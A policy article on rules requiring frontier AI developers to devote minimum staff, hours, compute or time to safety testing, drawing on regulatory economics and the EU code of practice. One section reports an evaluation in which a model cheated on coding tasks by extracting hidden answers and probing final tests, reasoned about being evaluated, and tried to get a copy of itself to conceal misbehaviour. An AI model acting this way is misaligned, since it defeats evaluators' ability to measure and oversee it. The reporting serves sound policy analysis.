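# Minimum safety resourcing rules for AI: requiring staff or labour hours for safety testing

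## What is a minimum safety resourcing rule?

A minimum safety resourcing rule requires a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to devote at least a set amount of staff, working hours, money, computing power or time to testing its systems for danger. Proposals for such rules concern frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies already test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, whether it behaves in unintended ways, and whether its safeguards work. Developers still largely decide how much testing each model gets, and a resourcing rule would limit that choice.

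Suppose a law requires a developer to spend at least 4,000 qualified labour hours, an illustrative figure, testing each new frontier model before release. At 40 hours a week, that is 100 weeks of work for one person, or ten weeks for ten people. Over a year, it is about two full-time equivalents, where one full-time equivalent is one person's full working time or the same amount of work split among part-time staff. The 4,000 hours are the resourcing floor, the least time the company can legally spend on testing. Without the word "qualified", the company could count hours worked by anyone on its payroll. The drafters would also have to decide which models the law covers, which tasks count as testing, and whether the company may count hours worked by an external evaluator, a tester independent of the developer.

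A minimum resourcing rule requires a set amount of safety testing but does not decide whether the model is released. A developer that works its required 4,000 hours and discovers that the model gives real help with a biological weapon has complied in full, and something else has to stop the release, such as a licence condition, the threat of liability or the company's own policy. A developer whose testers find nothing alarming in the first 500 hours must still complete the other 3,500.

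### Input, process and outcome rules

The 4,000-hour requirement is an input rule, which fixes the resources that a company must put into an activity. An outcome rule fixes a result that the company must achieve or avoid, whatever it spends. One example would be a ban on releasing any model that gives a novice working instructions for a nerve agent. A process rule fixes the plans, procedures and records that a company must have for managing a risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies largely on process rules. According to a summary by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the law requires large frontier developers to assess and manage listed risks, including autonomous cyberattacks and systems that evade their developers' control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts a similar duty on the companies that sign it, and also has some clauses on resources.

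These distinctions draw heavily on *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator intervenes. "Management-based" rules apply at the planning stage and make the company analyse its own risks and write procedures for them. "Technology-based" rules apply at the acting stage and prescribe equipment or steps. "Performance-based" rules apply at the output stage and require a social result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Process rules correspond fairly directly to the planning stage, and outcome rules to the output stage.

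This scheme has no separate category for a rule on staff or hours. Such a rule fits best at the acting stage, because it applies to testing while people are doing it, but it fits only loosely. Acting-stage rules ordinarily specify a device or a procedure, whereas a minimum-hours rule specifies a quantity and leaves the procedure open. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, follows other work by Coglianese in placing rules on a spectrum according to how much discretion the company keeps, from design standards, which prescribe means, to performance standards, which prescribe results. A minimum-hours rule is also hard to place on this spectrum, because the company has no discretion over the minimum amount of work but a great deal over its content.

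US meat regulation illustrates how labour, process and outcome rules differ. The law requires government inspectors to be continuously present in processing plants, where they have traditionally looked at and smelled the carcasses. This is close to a labour rule, although the state supplies the inspectors, not the company. Microbes are hard to detect this way, and in 1996 the Department of Agriculture added a process rule. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, each firm must now identify the hazards at every stage of processing, pick the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and keep records that inspectors can review. The firm chooses the limits and the methods. A plan could cover all of this thoroughly without specifying how many people carry it out. An outcome rule would cap the contamination in the meat that leaves the plant.

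A process rule can require nothing more than a plan. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the firms do not have to carry the plans out. An input rule, by contrast, can require a company to do thousands of hours of testing without requiring it to explain what the testing is for.

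Some writers on AI policy divide the field differently. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A minimum number of hours would count as process regulation in this wider sense, but none of the paper's 15 regulatory goals is a minimum of staff or hours. The goals include having developers conduct and report internal risk assessments, commission independent ones, and document their computing resources. A duty to report computing resources differs from a minimum because it does not require a company to use any particular amount.

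A resourcing floor also differs from the thresholds in many AI bills. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models. According to Quartz (2026), the requirement would apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. All three thresholds measure size, and two of them, training computation and research spending, measure inputs, but they are used to determine who must submit to testing. A company just over the thresholds would face the same requirement as one ten times larger, and the thresholds don't indicate how much testing is enough.

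### What a floor can count

A regulator that wants a floor has to pick a unit, and there are five obvious candidates. The amounts in the table are illustrations.

| Unit | A floor in that unit | What it leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 30 safety testers on the staff | What the testers do all day, and how many models they have to cover |
| Labour hours | 4,000 qualified hours per model | How good the work is, and any testing that software does without people |
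| Share of budget | 5 per cent of research and development spending | What the money buys, and whether any of it reaches the model about to go on sale |
| Share of computing power | 5 per cent of the company's computing power | The people who design the tests and interpret the results |
| Calendar time | 60 days between the end of training and release | Whether anyone works on the model while the days pass |

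The choice between a fixed amount and a share matters as much as the choice of unit. A share grows with the company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a frontier developer whose computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5 per cent for safety provides twice as much computation after half a year. In a field that expands this fast, a fixed amount would soon be trivial unless it were regularly revised. Some commitments are expressed as shares but work like fixed amounts. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to dedicate, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date to work on controlling superintelligent AI. The pledge did not cover computing power acquired later.

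A rule can also combine units, for example by requiring a company to spend a certain sum over a certain number of weeks. The company then can't comply just by signing one expensive contract in an afternoon, or by letting a waiting period pass without doing anything, though the rule still doesn't ensure that the work is good.

### The proposals so far

The best-known demand for a minimum is about money. In October 2023, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to "ensuring safety and ethical use". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two founders of modern machine learning, and their co-authors included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They objected that far more resources were going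 into making AI systems more powerful than into making them safe. They presented one-third as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities, and did not derive the figure from any estimate of what the safety work would cost.

Bengio and colleagues kept the one-third fraction, addressed to the same companies and funders, in the revised version that *Science* published in 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They now directed the money towards the research challenges listed in the paper, which include evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, as well as towards safety and ethical use in general. The 2023 text had also named better risk evaluation as a research problem, but it tied the one-third less directly to its list. Testing therefore falls within the one-third in both versions, more plainly in 2024, but neither version sets aside a specific share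 for it.

The one-third figure appears in the 2023 paper's section on redirecting technical research. A separate section on governance recommends that regulators require model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and access to advanced systems before deployment so that regulators can evaluate them. That section does not call on governments to make the one-third compulsory for companies.

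Hinton has since expressed the demand as a share of computing power. BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reported that he wanted companies to devote 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources to studying how AI might escape human control. In a 2025 interview with CBS News, he put the figure at "like a third". A third of a company's computing power can differ greatly from a third of its research budget, because the budget also pays salaries and much of the computing power may be serving customers. CBS News asked the AI companies in its report what fraction of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number.

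The closest thing to a worked-out floor is in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It responded to an open letter from the previous month, in which more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. One of its options combines two minimum shares of computing power. On its example figures, at least 70 per cent would go to serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The safety share would start at about 5 per cent, which the AI Futures Project considers tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results of this research, with limited exceptions, or else donate the computing power to outside safety non-profits.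 The publication requirement is meant to spare the auditor from judging what is really safety work, since a company that used the safety share for capability research would be giving the benefits to its competitors.

This proposal is more specific than the one-third call because it has a number, an enforcement method and a timetable. However, it is based on about a week's work, and its authors call their ideas tentative. It also counts computation for research, so a company could meet the 25 per cent share with experiments on small models and have nobody testing the system it was about to release.

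Other proposals from 2026 don't set a quantity of safety resources. In August IFP, a US think tank, suggested that once automated AI research passes certain danger thresholds, the government should give companies incentives to move "compute and talent" into safer uses, including safety research. This would encourage companies to shift staff to safer work but not require it. In September OpenAI asked Congress for binding national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, published by The Next Web, lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates before deployment. As reported, these rules would require testing and independent involvement but set no minimum time for either, so a company could pass an evaluation gate whether it spent a week or six months on the evaluation.

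Labour hours do appear in an older and much more obscure forum post on safety standards, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. The post sketched rules that pair a triggering condition, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, with an obligation that applies once a model meets the condition. One possible obligation was to raise safety research to a set percentage of all research hours, though even those hours need not go to testing any particular model. Another was to spend a set share of revenue each month on attempts to break into the company's own systems. The most elaborate was a round of adversarial testing in which the developer pays outside auditors at least a certain sum over a certain number of months. If the auditors find a hazard that meets a written specification, the developer must try to fix it and go through another round, until a round finds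 nothing. This combines an input rule with an outcome rule, so the testers' findings have consequences, which a minimum alone does not ensure. The author put the list together in a few hours and left nearly all the numbers blank, so it is evidence of little more than that the idea was in circulation.

Requiring a share of research spending and requiring a minimum amount of testing labour can have very different results. Under the proposed one-third share, a developer that spends $3 billion a year on AI research and development would put $1 billion into safety and ethical use. It could spend all of that on long-term studies of how neural networks represent information and do no testing on its next model. The 4,000-hour minimum would cost it $1 million per model, assuming $250 an hour, and it could meet that requirement without funding any safety research. If the developer doubled its research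 budget, the one-third share would also double, but the required hours would rise only if it released more models.

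## Why regulate the effort put into testing rather than its result?

When a regulator can measure the result it wants, regulating that result directly is usually better. An inspector who can test drinking water for lead doesn't need to know how many chemists the water company employs, and the company can find the cheapest way to keep the lead out. Requiring a minimum number of chemists would limit that freedom without guaranteeing clean water. Minimum resourcing rules become attractive only when regulators have no good way to tell whether the result is safe, and regulators of frontier AI are close to that position.

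### Why the result is hard to see

The worst harms are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each carelessly tested model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A developer that releases three such models a year has an even chance of going 23 years without one. Until a disaster happened, its record would look the same as a careful competitor's, and a regulator that punished only disasters would have no grounds to act. If one did happen, the damage might exceed the value of everything the company owned, so a fine or an award of damages would recover only part of it.

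An outcome rule could act earlier by treating test results as a stand-in for harm. It might bar the release of any model that fails a test of whether it can help with biological weapons. But a model can pass such a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Getting a model to show the most it can do during a test, called elicitation, takes skill and time. Testers have to try different instructions, give the model suitable tools and let it make many attempts. A company that does little of this will see less ability than a determined user finds later. A rule that blocks release after a bad result also gives the company a reason to elicit weakly, since more searching can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. A minimum number of testing hours reduces this temptation because the company can't stop early, though it can still spend the hours searching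 where it expects to find nothing.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers whether the American system for approving new drugs would suit frontier AI, and identifies measuring risk as one of the weak points. Toxicologists know that many drugs can damage the liver, know how to detect the damage and can estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable list of what a general-purpose model might do wrong, let alone how likely each failure is. Tests that judge a model only by its behaviour can also mislead, for instance when the training data included the test questions. Adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, tends to cover only problems the testers have already imagined. The paper compares it with bank stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not allow for a severe enough fall in house prices.

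Even a specialist external evaluator can be unable to say what a model scored. In June METR (2026) reported that it had tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of them. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. METR detected such cheating more often than with any public model it had run on the same software set-up.

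The estimate then depended on how METR scored the cheating. Its standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure and gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

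If a law had banned the release of models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under the first scoring method and failed under the other two. The company and the regulator could have argued for months about which method the law meant. This example covers only one model and one kind of test, and a time horizon measures skill at software tasks, not danger. More testing hours might not have settled the matter either, since METR could have run the same tasks for another thousand hours and still faced the same dispute over scoring. It would have done better to have people read the model's attempts and build tasks that are harder to exploit. A rule can require a minimum total of labour hours, but that figure alone doesn't direct anyone to do this work.

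Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the better result might mean that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR adds that conventional pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

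The terms of the evaluation are another reason to be cautious about basing a rule on such results. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When the developer does not bear the loss

Poor visibility would matter less if a developer stood to lose as much from a disaster as everyone else combined. It would then have good reason to test as much as the danger warranted, even with no regulator watching. Liability can create this incentive by making whoever causes harm pay for it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with rules that constrain conduct in advance, and identifies four factors that determine which is preferable: who knows more about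 the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm in full, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to administer.

For frontier AI, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. The developer knows more about its model than any regulator does, which favours liability, because liability lets the developer choose the precautions. Administrative costs probably favour it too, since courts act only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect every developer every year. Developers' ability to pay favours liability only for smaller harms, because a developer with billions of dollars in revenue can compensate the customers of a hacked bank but not the victims of a pandemic. A developer may also never face a claim, because people who lose money to an AI-assisted cyberattack may not find out which model the attackers used, or whether they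 used one.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation in a formal model. Liability produces too little care because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full. Regulation also fails to produce the right level of care, because the regulator lacks perfect information. Neither is better in every case, and using both generally does more good than relying on one. Injurers' inability to pay is therefore a reason for some constraint in advance, but that constraint could equally be a licence, a process rule or a minimum number of testing hours. The case for requiring hours in particular depends on what the hours achieve and how easily a regulator can check them.

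### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model contains a dangerous flaw, and testers who work for h hours fail to find it with probability e^(−h/2000), where e is about 2.718. With no testing they are certain to miss it. After 2,000 hours the chance of a miss is 37 per cent, and after 4,000 it is about 14 per cent, so each further block of hours helps less than the one before. An hour costs $150 and a miss costs L dollars. Whoever chooses the hours therefore faces an expected cost of

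C(h) = 150h + L × e^(−h/2000)

Testing raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when one more hour costs exactly as much as it saves:

150 = (L/2000) × e^(−h/2000)

Rearranging this gives the chance of a miss at the best number of hours, and from that the number of hours:

e^(−h/2000) = 300,000/L

h = 2000 × ln(L/300,000)

Testing for 2,000 hours costs $300,000, so anyone who would lose less than that from a missed problem is better off not testing at all.

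Now suppose a missed flaw costs the company $0.6 million and society as a whole $30 million. The company's best choice is 2000 × ln 2, or about 1,386 hours of testing, at which it misses the flaw half the time. The best choice for society is 2000 × ln 100, or about 9,210 hours, at which the miss rate is 1 per cent. The company would not voluntarily test for that long, because the additional hours would cost it about $1.17 million and reduce its expected losses by only $0.29 million.

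A law could require at least 9,210 hours of testing, but some of the reported hours might be fictitious. The table assumes that fictitious hours are ordinary work the company has relabelled as testing, so they add no cost and produce no findings.

| Case | Real testing hours | Chance of a miss | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1,386 | 50% | $0.21m | $15.0m | $15.2m |
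| Floor of 9,210 hours, all real | 9,210 | 1% | $1.38m | $0.3m | $1.7m |
| Same floor, 40% fictitious | 5,526 | 6.3% | $0.83m | $1.9m | $2.7m |
| Same floor, but hours beyond 1,386 find nothing | 9,210 | 50% | $1.38m | $15.0m | $16.4m |

In the third row, 40 per cent of the hours are fictitious and the miss rate is six times what the legislators intended, but society is still more than $12 million better off than with no floor. This is because testing finds most of the flaws in the early hours, and a partly honest company still has to work several thousand more hours than it would have chosen. If it relabelled all the extra hours, it would work only the 1,386 hours it would have chosen without the floor, and the floor would achieve nothing.

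The fourth row drops the assumption behind all the others, that testers keep having new ideas. Here they run out after 1,386 hours and then repeat themselves. The company complies fully and honestly and spends another $1.17 million, but it misses the flaw as often as before. A regulator that looked only at timesheets could not tell this company from the one in the second row.

Reality may lie between these cases. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the available tests cannot reveal the flaw, perhaps because the model recognises the tests and behaves well. The chance of a miss becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−h/2000), and no number of hours brings it below 30 per cent. The best number of hours for society hardly changes, at about 8,500, because testing is still worthwhile for the flaws it can find. But more than $9 million of expected harm remains, and only a different kind of test would reduce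 it.

To use this formula, a regulator would need to know how fast testers find flaws more precisely than how much harm a miss would cause. If a miss cost society $300 million instead of $30 million, the best figure would rise by only about 4,600 hours, so a rough estimate of the harm may be good enough. If testers were instead half as productive, with 4,000 in place of 2,000 in the exponent, the best figure for society would be about 15,600 hours, and the company would choose none. The regulator is likely to know less about testers' speed than the company does, and Shavell's model assumes that regulators lack this kind of information.

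The example may overstate how much testing the company would do, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the model certainly has the flaw. If only one model in ten had such a flaw, society would want about 4,600 hours of testing for each model, but the company's expected loss would fall to $60,000 and it would do no testing. Second, testers may cost more than the example assumes. At $250 an hour, the rate in the earlier illustration of a 4,000-hour floor, the company would stop after about 365 hours, while society would still want about 8,200.

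### Are hours easier to check than safety?

A floor on testing hours is useful only if the regulator can count real hours more reliably than it can judge the finished model. Economists have studied a similar choice in pay, where an employer can reward inputs, such as hours, or outputs, such as sales (Maskin and Riley, 1984, *Input versus output incentive schemes*). Lazear and Rosen (1981) explain that paying for input is generally preferable because it spares workers the risk of bad luck. But when the employer cannot observe input closely, paying for it encourages shirking, and paying for output may be better despite the added risk.

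Punishing a developer for disasters is like paying a worker for output, with the regulator in the employer's place. A careful developer may still have a disaster through bad luck, while a careless one may avoid disaster for decades. Compliance with a rule on hours doesn't depend on luck in this way. The comparison with employment is inexact in two respects. A salesman's results come in every week, but AI disasters are so rare that the regulator has almost no results to judge by, which strengthens the case for monitoring hours, even imperfectly. However, the developer pays for the hours rather than the regulator, so it gains from every hour it reports but doesn't work. This weakens the case, because it makes shirking at least as serious a problem here as in employment.

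A breach of an hours rule is also easier to prove. To show that a company worked fewer hours than required, an official can compare payrolls, timesheets, contracts and computer logs, which is ordinary work for an auditor. To show that a model is unsafe, the regulator needs access to the model, experts as good as the company's own, and an agreed way of scoring the test. Police similarly enforce speed limits because they can measure speed in a second, although the public really wants careful driving and a driver can be reckless at any speed.

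When violations are easier to prove, the regulator can deter them with smaller penalties. In the worked example, a company that ignores the floor gains about $0.88 million, which is the labour cost it saves minus the additional loss it expects. If the regulator catches one violator in ten, the fine has to exceed $8.8 million to make ignoring the floor unprofitable. If it catches nine in ten, about $1 million is enough. But these detection rates apply to companies that have clearly worked too few hours. Catching a company that has relabelled other work as safety testing is harder, because the auditor has to decide what each hour was for.

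Carpenter and Ezell treat the measurability of a risk and the visibility of testing as separate conditions for a drug-style approval regime. An input rule suits cases where a regulator may be able to see that testing took place but cannot measure the risk. In medicine, they note, a company's testing is highly visible. The company must register an experimental drug with the government, hospitals and funding bodies are involved in the trials, and outside scientists and statisticians routinely help to design them. AI developers work with few such institutions. Their documentation is inconsistent, and they may keep no detailed record of some internal tests. A law that required a minimum number of testing hours would therefore first have to require developers to record those hours.

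Drug regulation also suggests that an hours floor would be easier to enforce before release than afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Before approval, by contrast, the agency can keep a drug off the market, and Carpenter and Ezell argue that this veto gives companies a reason to test more and to follow the agency's methods more closely. This suggests that testing hours do more good when someone who can block the release reviews the results. The FDA's veto rests on better evidence than an AI regulator could expect, though, because drug trials measure known kinds of harm in defined groups of patients.

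### The work that the rule does not count

A minimum-hours rule can do harm even when every reported hour is real. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. If only one of a worker's several tasks affects their pay, they shift effort to it from the others. A machine operator paid for each finished part has a reason to neglect the machine's maintenance, and the neglect gets worse the more strongly the operator responds to the incentive.

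Safety testing needs its own kind of maintenance, in which staff invent new tests, read thousands of pages of model output, work out why safeguards failed, and repair them. Suppose that a company's safety staff can give 12,000 hours to each model. Without a legal requirement, they spend 5,000 hours running tests and 7,000 on the other work, and on the curve in the worked example they miss 8 per cent of flaws. A law then requires 9,210 hours of testing and counts only time spent running tests. The company moves staff across, which leaves 2,790 hours for everything else. The tests become outdated, and testers find flaws at half the earlier speed. The miss rate rises to 10 per cent, even though staff spend 84 per cent more time running tests.

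The regulator could also count hours spent designing tests and fixing the problems they uncover, but these are harder to check, and ease of checking was part of the appeal of regulating hours. An auditor can more easily establish that an engineer spent an afternoon running a test than that she spent it thinking about what to test next. Another remedy is to have one team run the required tests and another, with its own budget, design them and fix the problems they uncover. A minimum for the first team then need not take resources from the second. In a field with few specialists, the company may still move its best people to the work that counts towards the minimum.

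An hours floor distorts less than a piece rate because it rewards additional hours only up to the minimum. A company that already exceeds the floor has no reason to reassign staff, and a company that can hire more testers can comply without taking people off other work. The danger is greatest where skilled testers are scarce, the floor is far above current practice, and the uncounted work matters most. If all three conditions hold, Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning supports a lower floor, or none.

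### Two models of safety floors in AI supply chains

A frontier developer often sells access to its model to other firms, which adapt it for purposes such as medicine or customer service, so a law has to specify which firms its requirements apply to. Two theoretical papers analyse the effects of a minimum safety requirement at different points in this chain, and their conclusions differ on whether a weak requirement can make matters worse.

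*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts its model. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms, which then agree on how to share the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the product, and the specialist can then make it safer. Each firm maximises its own profit, and either can walk away. In the simplest version, revenue grows in proportion to the final level of safety, while each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

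With all the cost and revenue parameters set to 1 and the revenue split equally, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety if there is no regulation. Safety reaches 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875. (The units have no meaning outside the model.) Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to bring safety to at least 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The developer can then stop contributing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist provides all the safety itself, because it still makes a tiny profit by staying in the market. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005. With this split, the formulas in the paper imply that the developer also stops contributing at any other floor between 0.375 and 0.50, so safety can fall by up to a quarter.

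Laufer and colleagues also get a level of 0.49 when the firms can renegotiate their shares. They prove that in every game of this form, as long as both firms receive some of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone lowers safety. They then add performance as a second attribute and solve 49,686 simulated games. Floors backfire again when they are just below the unregulated level and fall mainly on the specialist.

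Floors on both firms can have the opposite effect. When the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles to 1 and each firm earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Both firms would prefer this arrangement but couldn't rely on it without regulation, because once the developer has invested, the specialist does better by adding less than it promised. The law makes the promise binding, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

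In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that minimum safety requirements don't backfire in a model where one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect, then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. The firms then collect further safety data themselves and compete for customers. More data make accidents less likely, with diminishing returns. A requirement on the finished product changes nothing if it is no higher than what the firms would choose anyway. If it is higher, total investment rises and the provider's own contribution doesn't fall. A requirement on the provider never reduces total investment either.

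Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and to the fact that it does not directly model downstream competition or bargaining. The formulas in the two papers allow a more specific explanation. Without regulation, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' game adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so the product loses exactly as much safety as the developer holds back. The firms in Tsoy's model aim for a total level of safety that depends on what accidents cost them. If the provider does less, they make up the difference, so a floor below that total gives the provider nothing to exploit. The provider also negotiates its fees after it has invested, so it receives part of what its safety work is worth to its customers.

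Which account fits better depends on the danger. A travel agency can collect examples of bad legal advice and train its chatbot to avoid them, much as Tsoy assumes. But the agency cannot find out whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen, and it would not know how to fix the problem. For such dangers, a minimum effort requirement for downstream firms would demand work they cannot do, and the frontier developer might cite their legal duty as a reason to do less itself.

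Neither model contains an hours floor like the one in the worked example. Laufer and colleagues set a floor on the level of safety, which is an outcome, and assume the regulator can check it. Tsoy measures investment by the amount of safety data, which is an input, but a known formula converts data into a lower accident rate, so requiring the input is equivalent to requiring the result. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. These assumptions remove most of the reasons for an hours floor. The models are more useful for deciding whom to regulate, although their results differ for a floor on downstream firms alone. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak downstream floor can lead the developer to cut its own contribution, whereas in Tsoy's, a downstream floor never lowers the provider's investment and can raise it. In both, a suitable floor that binds the upstream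 developer directly can make the product safer, though Tsoy notes that a very strict floor could drive the provider out of the market. Starting with the developer also makes practical sense for frontier dangers because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, the firms that deploy a model may lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it as rigorously.

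## What do AI laws and company pledges now require?

No AI law appears to set a minimum for safety staff, testing hours or the share of computing power used for safety. As of early December 2026, the closest equivalent is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise adequate staff, time and computing power for testing but no specific amount. US state laws and federal bills focus on plans, reports and audits. A few companies have made numerical commitments, but outsiders have had little way to check them.

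### The European code's resource clauses

The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

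The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official text. Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's management must oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing the model's risks. These resources must include staff, money, computing power and access to information, and they must be "appropriate" to the risks. The glossary makes such lists a minimum, so a company couldn't provide money without staff. But the measure sets no amounts. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers accept as best. If every provider tested for only a week, a company that did the same could claim to follow best practice, though it would still have to argue that a week suited the risk.

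Appendix 3.4 has more detail on the teams that carry out the tests. Each team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger, so a team that tests for help with biological weapons needs to understand both machine learning and biology. The appendix lists three indicative qualifications, any of which can suffice:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
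- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a related one.

A legislator who wanted to require 4,000 "qualified" hours could use this list to define "qualified". That definition would exclude sales staff but include most experienced machine-learning engineers, some of whom may never have tested a model for danger.

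The team must also have adequate staffing, computing power and engineering support. According to the appendix, computing power allows testers to run long evaluations, repeat them and run several at once, while engineers look for software bugs and refusals that might make the model seem less capable than it is. These provisions address weak elicitation more directly than a set number of hours would, because they link resources to the ways a test can go wrong.

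Companies must allow enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The figure is guidance rather than a minimum, so a company could defend ten days for a familiar test of a familiar risk, and might need much more than 20 for a new method. The period covers calendar time, not hours of labour. One tester working eight hours a day would supply 160 hours in 20 days, so reaching 4,000 hours would take 25 full-time testers.

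A signatory must normally also bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate time and resources. The signatory may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff. This is reasonable because a developer that dictated an evaluator's staffing would compromise the evaluator's independence. But an evaluator that admits it is short of staff may lose the work. The code requires external evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer, which should reduce the pressure to hide a shortage, but the clause doesn't require anyone to verify the assurance.

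The duty to use external evaluators does not apply if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the company must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The detailed rules in Appendix 3 apply only to the full assessment, which a company must complete before it puts a model on the market and repeat in certain circumstances afterwards. Lighter checks during development need not meet these rules, although the general duty in Measure 8.2 continues throughout.

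### What enforcement adds

Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for new general-purpose models, and it will be able to enforce them for existing models from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

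Careless testing could therefore now lead to a costly fine. But the fine would be for breaching the Act, which contains no staffing figure either. An official who thought four testers were too few would have to show that their evaluation fell short of what the Act requires. That would mean judging the quality of the testing, which is the difficult task a minimum-hours rule is meant to avoid.

The code helps the official somewhat by requiring signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and supply evidence of them on request. A decision to give a team only ten days could well be one of these. But the documentation measure doesn't mention hours worked, so a company might have a written justification for its staffing and no timesheets to compare it with.

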